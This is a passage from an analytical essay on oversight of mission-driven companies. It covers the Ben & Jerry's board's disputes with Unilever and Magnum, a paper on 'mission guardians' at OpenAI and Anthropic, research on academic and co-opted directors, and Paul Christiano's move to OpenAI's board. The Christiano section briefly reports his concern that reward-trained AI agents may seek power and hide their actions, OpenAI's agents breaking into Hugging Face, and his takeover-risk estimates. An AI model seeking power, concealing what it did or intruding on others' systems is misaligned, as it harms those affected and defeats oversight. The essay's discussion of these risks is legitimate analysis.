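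The directors sued Unilever in July 2022 and settled in December. Unilever agreed to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective, and to pay $5 million over two years to human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. These were real concessions, and the directors got them through a contract they could enforce in court. But Unilever rejected the first groups Mittal chose, and an arbitrator ruled in March 2024 that the refusal was reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again, claiming that Unilever had blocked donations and four attempts to speak about Israel. Unilever denied the claims.

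In December 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands, including Ben & Jerry's, as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum introduced a nine-year limit on board service that counted years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two other directors. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned instead of signing, leaving only Magnum's two appointees.

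Resigning helped the members of Axon's board because Smith wanted their approval and was sorry to lose them. At Ben and Jerry's, it helped Magnum, which was already trying to replace its critics. A threat to resign gives someone leverage only if the company would rather keep them. Greenfield had the same problem when he left his ceremonial role in September 2025 to protest the brand's loss of independence. His departure attracted attention, but Magnum still remade the board.

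The dispute over control is now in federal court. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that had received about $5 million a year from the company, joined the lawsuit in March 2026 after its funding stopped (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). Magnum replied that its changes were ordinary corporate governance and followed the merger agreement.

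On 21 August a judge dismissed large parts of the case (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026), but several claims about control of the company survived. Days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and indicated that it meant to replace the foundation. Cohen said the company had appointed the directors improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments gave the company the governance that the merger agreement required (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*, 2026).

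The new directors do not seem to have been chosen just to keep quiet. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) lists their experience in environmental and social justice, civil rights, economic equity and free speech. The company has also kept campaigning. When Cohen complained in September that it had shied away from criticising the Trump administration, a spokesperson pointed to its recent stands on immigration enforcement and voting rights, and to a campaign called "Fudge Fascism" (Food Processing, *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight, Ben & Jerry's Shows its New*, 2026). But Magnum may be content with all of these campaigns. The new directors will show whether they are independent when they want to take a stand that Magnum opposes.

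By late October the board had five independent members, and the founders were exploring a plan to separate the brand from Magnum and give its employees shares. Magnum answered that Ben & Jerry's was not for sale. Cohen admitted that he could only try to increase public pressure on Magnum, according to Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération visant à séparer*.

### The comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic

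Jesse Fried, the Harvard professor who said that Anthropic had watered down its Trust, wrote the 2026 paper on Ben & Jerry's with Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate at Harvard. They call the directors of Ben & Jerry's and of OpenAI's nonprofit, and the trustees of Anthropic, "self-appointed mission guardians". Such guardians choose their own successors and can put a social mission ahead of investors' interests.

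The usual criticism of guardians is that they will do too little. No contract can pay them for benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure that benefit, while investors, founders and employees with shares all push for profit. Fried and Reiter accept this but add that guardians can also do too much, a combination they call "double trouble". Since investors can't replace guardians and no reward depends on their success, little stops them from taking a drastic step that hurts both investors and the mission.

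They see it at both companies where investors had no way to dismiss the guardians:

- At Ben & Jerry's, the directors damaged Unilever, and Zinger ended up with a permanent right to make the sales they had tried to stop.
- At OpenAI, dismissing Altman nearly destroyed the company. He ended up back in charge, and several of the researchers most concerned about safety later went to start competing companies.

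Anthropic has avoided such a crisis, and Fried and Reiter think this may be because a large enough majority of its stockholders can end the Trust. Fried told Gioino that the trustees would probably back off if investors strongly opposed their plans (*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, 2026).

Fried and Reiter anticipate the objection that foundations and trusts control other successful companies without trouble, and they are right that the calm at Hershey, the chocolate maker, is weak evidence about OpenAI. A charitable trust controls Hershey, and a foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the drug company. Hershey's profits pay for a school and Novo Nordisk's pay for medical research, so their controllers want the companies to make money. OpenAI's nonprofit, however, may have to stop a profitable product because it is dangerous.

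Their evidence is weaker than the phrase "double trouble" suggests. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in a very short period in July 2021, and Gioino puts the fall over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. But Unilever also published disappointing results that July, and rising commodity prices were cutting into its margins. The paper links the departure of Unilever's chief executive to the boycott, but a Reuters headline it cites connected his exit with a "GSK debacle", Unilever's failed attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business. The boycott clearly hurt Unilever, but nobody has worked out how much of the damage it caused.

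The directors may also have achieved the opposite of their aim. Zinger would probably have kept selling the ice cream as a licensee if they had said nothing, but because they objected, he now sells it as an owner, without the English trademarks. A future board can no longer refuse to renew his licence, which is a setback for anyone who wanted the sales to end. For now, though, customers in the West Bank can buy the ice cream under either arrangement.

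Fried and Reiter also argue that the boycott fell outside the directors' authority, because the company's social mission was historically about matters such as sustainability and charitable giving, and because its charter calls the mission "nonpartisan". They have a point about the word "nonpartisan", but the same passage commits the company to eliminating injustice in "local, national and international communities", which gives the directors a better case than the paper allows. Fried discloses that he has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes, but not which side called him.

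At OpenAI, too, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened if the directors had done nothing. Safety researchers might have left anyway, since distrust of Altman predated the vote. Murati is a weak example of someone the directors cost the safety effort, because she had campaigned for Altman's return and stayed for months afterwards.

The two kinds of objection in this analogy are also very different. The directors of Ben & Jerry's took a position on a foreign conflict. They had no special knowledge of it, and it had little to do with the quality of the ice cream. A safety researcher who asks OpenAI to delay a model is judging the product itself, in a field she knows better than most of the managers. Her objection is more like a food scientist's warning about contamination than a boycott. Investors may dislike the delay, but they would also suffer if the product caused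 a disaster.

Three companies are too few to show how often guardians fail, especially since failures are much easier to see than successes. The Waterbury factory episode became public only because the directors later sued. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians might work well for long periods, as they did for two decades at Ben & Jerry's, but treat the crises as the main evidence. If the directors quietly improved a dozen decisions in that time, the arrangement may have done more good than harm, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

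The paper also calls the guardians at Ben & Jerry's "fully insulated" from investors, yet Magnum got rid of the independent directors by rewriting the bylaws. Fried and Reiter reply in a footnote that the legality of the change is in dispute, and that everyone had behaved for more than four years as if the directors were unaccountable. That is a fair reply for the period up to 2025, but the later history matters more to a safety researcher considering a seat, because it shows that even a strong contract may not protect her if she has to sue the owner to enforce it.

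OpenAI's safety committee is better protected on this point than Ben and Jerry's directors were, since two attorneys general can insist that it keep its powers, and no parent company can rewrite its rules. The closest parallel between the two companies is that their overseers had a right to say no but did not control what others needed to go ahead without them. Unilever kept the ice cream on sale by giving the business to someone the directors could not control. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff in 2023 would have had much the same effect, and the attorneys general can't stop OpenAI's engineers from leaving for a competitor.

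Fried and Reiter expect this to keep OpenAI's present directors cautious. They think another crisis is unlikely soon, partly because the engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere and partly because the new directors were presumably chosen to behave differently. The nonprofit also owns about a quarter of the business, so its directors have more money to give to causes they favour when the business does well. All of this makes another attempt to dismiss the chief executive less likely, but it also makes the directors less likely to stop a profitable launch when they should. The paper therefore supports the older fear, that guardians will do too little, almost as much as it supports the new one.

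The same problem affects its recommendation that companies give investors a way to remove the guardians. Fried and Reiter assume that a large majority of investors would not use that power when humanity was in real danger. But in most serious disputes, the trustees and investors would disagree about whether there was such a danger, and the investors would think the board was being overcautious.

Fried and Reiter think guardians at one or two companies would do society little good, because competitors without guardians would take up any profitable work those companies gave up. They advise regulators not to rely on companies to adopt such structures voluntarily. Toner and McCauley came to a similar conclusion after losing their board seats at OpenAI, though they were worried about the public, while Fried and Reiter write mainly about the risk to investors.

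## What studies of professors and other outside directors find

Safety researchers have held board seats at AI companies for only a few years, and most of what they did there is confidential. Economists have much more data on ordinary companies, where professors have served as directors for decades. The economists have compared companies with and without professors on the board, read the minutes of board meetings and followed the careers of directors who opposed management.

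Most of these studies use profits, share prices and executives' pay to measure how shareholders fare, and do not measure public safety. A director who delays a dangerous product may protect the public but reduce profits, and she would then look like a bad director in such a study.

### Do companies with professors do better?

Francis, Hasan and Wu (2015), in *Professors in the Boardroom and Their Impact on Corporate Governance*, studied the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies, from 1998 to 2011. They found that around 40% of the companies had at least one academic on the board. Academics made up about 14.3% of these companies' outside directors, according to *The Value of Academic Directors to Stakeholders*, a later paper that cites the study. The sample included 1,391 academics, according to a 2014 summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect, also titled *Professors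 in the Boardroom and Their Impact on Corporate Governance*.

Companies with academic directors had a higher Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by its book value, and a higher return on assets, a measure of profit. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Law Professors on Public Company Boards* (2020) gives the differences as 3.5% and 3%, respectively. These companies also had more patents and made better acquisitions.

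The results on supervision are more relevant to a safety researcher. At companies with academic directors, chief executives earned less and were more likely to lose their jobs for poor performance. Managers also made less use of discretionary accruals, accounting adjustments that can make profits look better. The academics attended more board meetings and sat on more committees than other directors. This suggests that professors, on average, do more than add prestige to a board.

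Professors without administrative jobs drove the link with performance, possibly because deans and university presidents have less time for the company and are more used to pleasing donors than arguing with them. Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, heads a university department, so whether he counts as an administrator would depend on the study's definition. An earlier version of the study found the most positive link for academics with business-related degrees, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Academics on Corporate Boards Increase Profits* (2013). Neither Kolter nor Paul Christiano belongs to that group.

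The correlation may also come more from differences between the companies than from anything the professors do. A successful company that does a lot of research has good reasons to want a scientist on its board, and it can probably attract a better one than a struggling company can. It would have many patents and high profits even if the professor contributed nothing.

White, Woidtke and colleagues (2013), in *Appointments of Academic Directors*, looked at how share prices moved when companies announced that academics were joining their boards. Companies seemed to choose professors of science, medicine and engineering for their expertise, and investors reacted favourably. They seemed to choose business and law professors for general expertise and prestige, and share prices hardly moved. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that business degrees had the most positive link with performance.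 Investors may have underrated those professors, or the companies that appointed them may have been doing well anyway.

Kolter resembles the scientists in this study because he knows how OpenAI's product works. But investors who welcome a chemist to the board of a drug company probably expect her to help it develop drugs. They might react differently to someone whose main job is to decide when the company should stop.

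### When Chinese professors had to resign

A better way to find out what professors contribute is to study companies that lost them for reasons unrelated to the business. *The value of academics*, by Chen, Garel and Tourani-Rad, studies such a case in China. In November 2015, the Ministry of Education issued a rule against university employees serving as directors of public companies. It mainly targeted senior officials, but many ordinary professors resigned too. Within six months, 330 academics had left their boards.

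When an academic resigned in this period, the company's shares fell 0.77% on average, compared with 0.10% for resignations by independent directors generally. The gap remained when Chen and colleagues compared the academics with similar non-academic directors who resigned from companies in the same industry at about the same time. Over the next two years, companies that had had academic directors also became about 1% less profitable relative to other companies.

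Share prices reacted more strongly to the loss of academics who worked only for their university, and where the chief executive chaired the board and so had more power. Chen and colleagues concluded that investors valued these professors as monitors of management. The evidence for their value as technical advisers was weaker, because investors did not react more strongly to losing a director who had an engineering degree or a PhD, or one at a company that did a lot of research.

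If the same is true of AI companies, a safety researcher's independence may matter at least as much as her technical knowledge. Kolter's outside work for Gray Swan, the AI security startup, would exclude him from the group whose departures investors minded most. Chen and colleagues also mention Francis and colleagues' concern that extra income from directorships may make academics easier to capture than other outside directors.

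The Chinese evidence is stronger on cause and effect, but it may not apply elsewhere. Many Chinese companies appoint only the minimum number of independent directors, which suggests they treat the requirement as a formality. Some of the academics had political connections, and investors reacted much more strongly when those in the highest government posts left.

### What directors do in meetings

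Directors seldom vote against the chief executive, even in private meetings. *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011), a working paper published in a finance journal in 2013, uses the full minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes cover one year per company between 2007 and 2009, and record 1,422 decisions and 1,037 updates from 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings.

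| What the boards did | How often |
|---|---|
| Supervised management rather than making business decisions | 67% of issues |
| Received only one option to consider | 99% of issues |
| Disagreed at least partly with the chief executive in a vote | 2.5% of cases |
| Failed to vote unanimously | 3.3% of cases |
| Asked for more information or a later update | 8% of issues |
| Took an initiative of their own | 8.1% of issues |

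(The paper's abstract gives 3.3% for disagreement with the chief executive, but the text uses that number for votes that were not unanimous.)

These boards were more active than the voting figures suggest. In 63% of meetings, directors asked for more information, took an initiative or declined to follow the chief executive on at least one issue. Kolter described a similar pattern at OpenAI, testifying to two formal requests for delay and many requests for information. The two requests for delay therefore don't show that his committee was unusually timid, though the rates are hard to compare without knowing how many releases it reviewed.

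The 99% figure is the most worrying one for a safety researcher. If managers bring the board one plan, directors can accept, amend or refuse it, and refusing is awkward when there is no alternative. A safety researcher could gain influence by insisting that managers present at least two options for each major release, such as launching now with certain safeguards or waiting a month for another test. Directors would then choose between plans, and she could win the vote without defeating the chief executive.

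The minutes also support the view that directors' public silence is weak evidence of what they do in private. At least two of the boards had clearly forced out a chief executive, which outsiders could not have learned from public information. But the minutes do not show directors constantly voting down management.

The companies were state-owned, which limits how far these results apply. Ministers appointed the directors, who earned only $185 to $350 per meeting and whose reappointment did not depend on performance. They had less reason to please the chief executive than directors he had helped choose, so votes against management may be even rarer at private companies. On the other hand, the minutes leave out conversations outside the boardroom, where a chief executive may learn that directors dislike a plan and drop it, though Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach think most board activity happens in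 the meetings.

### Who dissents, and what happens to them

Since 2004, China has required listed companies to disclose how independent directors vote. Jiang, Wan and Zhao used these records in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* to study 859 proposals from 2004 to 2012 on which at least one director dissented. Management or the controlling shareholders put forward nearly all proposals that reached a vote, so dissent usually meant confronting the people who ran the company.

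A simple count of dissenters could mislead, because some companies make worse proposals than others. Jiang and colleagues therefore compared directors who voted on the same proposal. Without its control variables, their main equation is:

$$\text{Dissent}_{i,k} = \beta X_i + \alpha_k + \varepsilon_{i,k}$$

The left side is 1 if director $i$ dissented on proposal $k$, and 0 if not. $X_i$ is a characteristic of the director, such as age, and $\beta$ measures how dissent varies with it. $\alpha_k$ accounts for everything the directors voting on the proposal have in common, including the company, the board and the quality of the proposal. The last term is the variation left over.

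Directors who were younger or had stronger reputations dissented more than others on the same board. Reputation was measured by favourable or neutral press coverage and by the number of boards a director sat on. These directors had more to gain from being known as careful monitors, or more to lose if a scandal damaged their name.

Directors in their first term dissented less than those in their second. Chinese directors can serve at most two three-year terms at a company, so first-term directors may want management's support for reappointment, which second-term directors no longer need. This suggests giving a safety researcher one long, non-renewable term. The drawback is that she would have to leave just when she knew the company best.

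Dissent rarely blocked a proposal and worked mainly by informing outsiders. In the week of a dissent, press coverage of the company rose to more than four times its usual level, and its share price fell 2.6% on average. Banks also lent less to these companies, and regulators took action against them more often.

Jiang and colleagues found that dissenters later gained more seats at other companies than directors on the same board who went along with management. They were also less likely to face penalties when the company broke the rules. But another study of Chinese directors, *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, reports that vigilant directors tended to lose more directorships and got no long-run reward for their reputation, even though investors valued their monitoring. One explanation it offers is that Chinese companies prefer lax directors, who are easier to control.

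The two results are hard to reconcile. Jiang and colleagues had the advantage of comparing people who faced the same proposal, but a director considering dissent could not count on being rewarded.

Most safety researchers rely less than professional directors on invitations to join other boards. Their careers depend on universities, research organisations and other researchers, many of whom would respect a well-founded objection. That should make dissent easier, but only if those people can find out about it. In China the law makes the vote public. At OpenAI, outsiders learned of Kolter's two requests only because of a lawsuit. Secrecy protects the company from embarrassment, but it also means that a researcher gains much less respect by objecting and loses much less by staying quiet.

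Publishing the votes at AI companies could, however, give executives a stronger reason to keep likely objectors off the board, because they would know that every objection would become news.

### Why a chief executive may tell an expert less

In 2007 the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira published a model of a board that both advises the chief executive and monitors him. If he shares what he knows, the board can advise him better, but it can also interfere more effectively with his plans, so the more closely he expects to be monitored, the less willing he is to share. A board that is friendly to management can therefore sometimes serve shareholders better than a tough one, because the chief executive tells it more.

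A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could work with a safety expert. Suppose a chief executive can either tell the board about a worrying test result or keep it to himself. If he keeps quiet, the directors give him no useful advice and never overrule him. If he tells them, their advice is worth $a$ to him, and there is a probability $p$ that they overrule him, which costs him $c$. He tells them only if the advice is worth more than the expected cost:

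$$a > p \times c$$

Suppose a chief executive is deciding whether to tell his board about a test result that reveals a problem. Being overruled would be a loss of 50 to him. An ordinary board gives advice worth 10 and would overrule him 10% of the time, so his expected loss is 5 and he tells the directors. If a safety expert joins, the advice is worth 15, but because she understands the test result, the chance of being overruled rises to 40%. His expected loss is now 20, so he keeps quiet. Adding the expert therefore lowers the chance that the board stops him from 10% to zero, because it never hears of the problem.

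But suppose he is also obliged to report such results, and keeping quiet carries an expected loss of 10 because the safety staff might tell the expert anyway. If he tells the board, he gains 15 from the advice but loses an expected 20, which leaves him 5 worse off. That is better than losing 10, so he tells the directors. With the expert on the board, they overrule him 40% of the time, four times as often as the ordinary board did.

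The model shows that adding an expert to a board without changing how the board gets information could make oversight worse. The expert needs a right to the test results and regular contact with the people who run the tests, preferably without their managers present. The model does not prove that OpenAI's chief executive kept information from Helen Toner and her colleagues because they were tough monitors. Carelessness could explain some of the same events.

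A later paper, *Biased Boards* (Baldenius, Meng and Qiu, 2016), models when tough directors are worth having. In the model, the best board leans towards the chief executive if he knows much more than the directors do and they can't commit in advance to how they will deal with him. If they can commit, the best board leans against him. A safety framework with clear launch criteria might serve as such a commitment, because managers would know beforehand which results would delay a launch. This is another reason it mattered that OpenAI had not written its safeguards for "critical" models in advance.

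In both models, a good decision is one that benefits the company's owners. If a launch could harm the public, friendly directors have a further disadvantage, because they may hear about the danger and approve the launch anyway.

### How co-opted is OpenAI's board?

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, proposed a simple way to estimate how many directors may feel loyal to the chief executive. They called it co-option:

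$$\text{co-option} = \frac{\text{directors appointed after the chief executive took office}}{\text{all directors on the board}}$$

A chief executive usually has some say in choosing new directors, who may then feel they owe him their seats. As co-option rose, chief executives became less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance. Their pay rose without becoming more closely tied to results, and their companies invested more. Pokharel (2015), in *Co-Opted Boards (Digest Summary)*, concluded that not all independent directors are effective monitors.

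This measure is much narrower than the sociologists' idea of co-optation, despite the similar name. It depends only on dates, not on what any director thought or did.

Sam Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019. Just before his dismissal in November 2023, the board had six members. Altman had been on the board since the beginning, and Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley were already directors when he took the job. Only Toner joined later, in 2021, so co-option was one in six, or about 17%.

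By early September 2026, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, had ten members. D'Angelo was the only outside director left from before 2019. If Altman was still on the board, the other eight had joined after he first became CEO, so co-option was 80%. Christiano's arrival later that month raises it to nine out of eleven, or about 82%, if nobody else has joined or left.

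Counting Altman's tenure from his reinstatement in November 2023 makes little difference, because it affects only Bret Taylor, who joined the board under the same agreement that brought Altman back. Larry Summers joined with Taylor but has since left. The table treats Taylor as already in place when Altman returned, and does not count Altman himself as a co-opted director.

| Board | Altman's tenure counted from | Co-opted directors | Co-option |
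|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dismissal, November 2023 | 2019 | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| Early September 2026 | 2019 | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Early September 2026 | November 2023 | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| After Christiano joined | 2019 | 9 of 11 | 82% |
| After Christiano joined | November 2023 | 8 of 11 | 73% |

If Taylor counts as arriving after Altman's return, the two starting dates give the same result. Either way, co-option is at least four times what it was when the board dismissed Altman.

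Coles and colleagues also measured the share of directors who are independent and were appointed before the chief executive. This measure was better at explaining how effectively boards monitored management than the conventional measure of board independence, which ignores when directors joined. In November 2023, two of OpenAI's six directors (33%), D'Angelo and McCauley, met both conditions. In early September 2026, counting from 2019, only D'Angelo did (10% of the board), and his independence is doubtful because his company, Quora, is a major customer of OpenAI.

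The rise in co-option may well matter. The first new directors joined a company whose staff and main investor had just shown that they would fight to keep Altman, and this probably affected how willing the directors were to confront him.

Co-option is nevertheless a poor measure of how docile a particular director is. In 2023 it would have classed only Toner as co-opted, and she voted to dismiss Altman. Brockman, who resigned as president in response to the dismissal, counted as not co-opted. If Altman's tenure is counted from his reinstatement, Taylor also counts as not co-opted, although Altman had suggested him as a director before the dismissal.

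The measure also rises the longer a chief executive stays, because eventually every director will have joined after him, even if he had no part in choosing any of them. Anthropic is an extreme example because Dario Amodei has led the company since its founding. All the directors chosen by its Long-Term Benefit Trust therefore count as co-opted, although the Trust was set up so that someone else would choose them.

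Such errors may partly cancel out across many companies, so the measure can reveal a general pattern, but it is unreliable for a single board of ten or eleven people. Kolter counts as co-opted under either starting date, but he is the only OpenAI director known to have testified about formally asking the company to delay its models.

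## The argument over joining, and Paul Christiano's move to OpenAI's board

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The next day Paul Christiano explained why he was joining the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which works on aligning advanced AI with human interests. He also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. Both men believed that AI could soon kill most or all of humanity, but Coxon left the industry while Christiano chose to help oversee one of its largest companies.

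### Christiano's roles and his statement

Christiano has a vote on the OpenAI Foundation's board and on its Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter chairs. He is a non-voting observer on the board of the business, OpenAI Group PBC, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards as a director, which overstates his power over the business.

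Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body where he has worked on testing frontier models. A footnote to the Foundation's announcement says that as an adviser he will recuse himself "from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". This must refer to his government work, since he could hardly serve on OpenAI's safety committee while recused from OpenAI matters. The government therefore loses his help in testing all models, including those of OpenAI's competitors. The announcement lists no recusals from the committee's work.

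Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the AI industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He gave two reasons. First, AI systems may soon be able to do AI research without people, and each improvement would then make them better at producing the next. He thinks that within six months of that point, the field could make more progress on algorithms than it has in nearly a decade. Second, companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He thinks recent incidents show that this danger is more than theoretical.

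Christiano said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. He wrote that the rest of the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard by which his presence on the committee is not evidence that OpenAI is safe.

In a footnote, Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He described the numbers as subjective beliefs that show roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and said he had no model that could produce precise or stable estimates. They do reveal something about the timing he expects. A steady risk of 4% a year would add up to less than 15%:

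$$1 - 0.96^3 \approx 11.5\%$$

To reach 15%, the second and third years have to carry a risk of about 6% each, so he expects the danger to grow.

His public warnings have become starker since he joined. At a Hinton Lecture in Toronto, he told the audience that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident", according to HeadTopics' *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (2026). In November, Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) quoted him as saying of AI companies' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now." The estimate of about 10% is more than double the one he gave in September, about ten weeks earlier, though "takeover" may not mean exactly what he had meant by loss of control.

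One of OpenAI's overseers has publicly called for the company to stop developing better algorithms, which are central to its business. There is no sign that it has stopped. His remarks are good evidence that the seat has not silenced him, but they don't show that it has given him influence.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician by training, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of data. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left Anthropic after only four months, before any of his shares vested, so he no longer stood to gain from the company's valuation.

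The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explained that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure it was under, though he did not claim it was fake. Researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not make such a decision alone. At the end of his announcement, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, he urged researchers at the companies to consider using the moment to demand different conditions.

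Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here", as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He was still an employee when he wrote this, so researchers can sometimes speak bluntly without leaving their company.

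Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views in about a day. Within days the heads of rival AI companies agreed that development should slow down, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Some supporters of faster development saw his exit as part of a coordinated plan to win regulation that would favour the biggest companies. Coxon said he had decided to leave on his own and had asked friends and people in AI safety for advice afterwards.

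Few people who resign can expect this much attention. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements from the leading companies since 2023, and judged that the earlier ones had less effect. Coxon also spoke two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when executives and journalists were already worried. He probably sped up promises that some executives were already close to making.

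Coxon and Christiano also gave up different things. Coxon trained models, so by leaving he stopped contributing to work he thought dangerous, and he had no vote to give up. Christiano could have turned down the seat and kept testing models for the government.

### The arguments for joining

Supporters of joining first point to expertise. Before Christiano arrived, Kolter was the only AI safety researcher among the committee's four members. If nobody else has joined or left, there are now two among five. How much this helps depends on the committee's voting rule, which OpenAI has not published. If stopping a launch takes a majority vote, Kolter used to need two allies, and he and Christiano now need only one. If a launch needs majority approval, Christiano's vote doesn't make blocking it easier, because Kolter needed only one ally before and the two researchers still need one now.

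The objection to Christiano's move is that his expertise was already in use at the government centre, where he could help test models from several companies, and now he oversees only one. But a government adviser can't halt an OpenAI release. The committee can, and it should have a member who understands how training can go wrong. The move looks worthwhile if the committee uses this power rather than mostly listening to briefings, which would waste his expertise.

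A seat should also give Christiano earlier and better information than an outsider gets, though Helen Toner's seat did not give her that. David Robinson must have known more about OpenAI's safety testing than any part-time director could. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, then quit later in 2026 and called the company's "culture" broken, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He objected to its reliance on releasing products and fixing problems afterward.

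Coxon's account of Anthropic is a more basic challenge to this argument. If the people building AI already understand the danger and carry on, telling one more person about it will not change much. Christiano's best answer is that he has a vote on a committee that can require a delay, which neither Robinson nor Coxon could do.

The third argument is that if a worried researcher refuses the seat, a less worried person will take it. This is more convincing for Christiano's seat than for most, because OpenAI had promised the attorneys general that within a year a second director would serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI could not leave that seat empty indefinitely, and a retired executive with no background in AI safety could have met the requirement.

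However, almost anyone can use the same reasoning to justify almost any job. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as racing to build powerful AI first on the theory that no competitor will act as responsibly. If every company believes this about itself, they all race. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Christiano, because a director who reviews launches doesn't speed up the race the way an engineer does. But the argument for joining also leaves out what researchers could achieve together. If the ten best-qualified candidates all refused to join without certain guarantees, OpenAI would have to grant the guarantees or choose someone whose appointment would reassure nobody. Each researcher who accepts without conditions makes it harder for the next one to insist on them.

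### The arguments against joining

The first objection is that OpenAI borrows Christiano's credibility. When he joined, the company was recovering from the Hugging Face intrusion and had just begun releasing Astra. The Foundation praised him as "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate.

Christiano limited the benefit to OpenAI by writing that the company was not on track. He has also gained some credibility from the company. The headlines about his warnings in November called him an "OpenAI board member", and a prediction of disaster is more newsworthy from one of the company's overseers than from a researcher at a nonprofit. But a politician deciding whether to regulate OpenAI may remember only that a well-known safety researcher sits on its committee, and his disclaimer does little to prevent that.

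Critics also worry that directors speak less openly once they join a board. In a LessWrong discussion of the *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, one commenter mocked Christiano for softening his writing. Another thought readers should know that his tone would have been less mild if he were not a director. A third found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing, and suggested that his growing alarm had outweighed any restraint. The lectures that followed support the third commenter's view.

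The public may also have lost less criticism from Christiano than his reputation suggests. Another participant had the impression that he had largely stopped commenting on the forum when he joined the government, and thought it reasonable for some people to give up their public voice to join a powerful institution while others stayed independent.

Christiano's warnings concern the industry's direction, and there is no public record of him criticising a particular OpenAI decision since he joined the board. Kolter had said even less. As of September, he had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his views, according to Sizov (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. The two directors probably know better than any outside expert what went wrong, but they have said almost nothing specific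 about it in public.

The next objection is that companies choose people who will agree with them. OpenAI's history with Christiano partly supports this and partly contradicts it. OpenAI's directors considered him, among other candidates, in 2023, when, according to Toner, Altman stalled the appointment of a safety expert. In 2026 the Foundation appointed him although he thought the company was on a dangerous course, and it said it wanted "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". The directors may have come to value his judgement, or they may have needed a respected critic after a bad summer.

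OpenAI still chose a particular kind of critic in Christiano, who worked there from 2017 to 2021 and has argued for years that researchers can make progress on alignment by working with the companies' systems. Someone who thought OpenAI should not exist would probably not be invited, but would also have little reason to attend committee meetings. Christiano has since called for a halt to algorithm work, a step few agreeable directors would have suggested.

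Finally, a director may have divided loyalties. Christiano is a former OpenAI employee, a government adviser and a former Anthropic trustee. METR, one of the organisations now assessing OpenAI's safeguards from inside, began as part of his research centre. These ties could help him, since he knows whom to ask when a briefing sounds wrong, but any of them could also make a confrontation awkward.

The LessWrong discussion also covered the standard exit agreement Christiano signed when he left OpenAI in 2021, which included a promise not to disparage the company. He had never mentioned this publicly, and one commenter saw it as a reason to doubt that he would blow the whistle if necessary. Christiano replied at length and said he had no OpenAI shares, either when he joined the government or now. A participant who had raised the concern found his explanation fairly reasonable. His lack of a financial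 stake is reassuring, but he kept quiet about the agreement for years, which shows how easily a private promise to a company can go unnoticed.

Another critic in the discussion, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, wrote that the affiliation had led safety researchers, "including both Paul and myself", to behave with low integrity. The critic resigned over the appointment from Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley where Christiano's ideas are influential. The critic considered the most important lesson of the past decade to be how thoroughly AI companies had captured the field of AI safety.

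### The case that industry captures its critics

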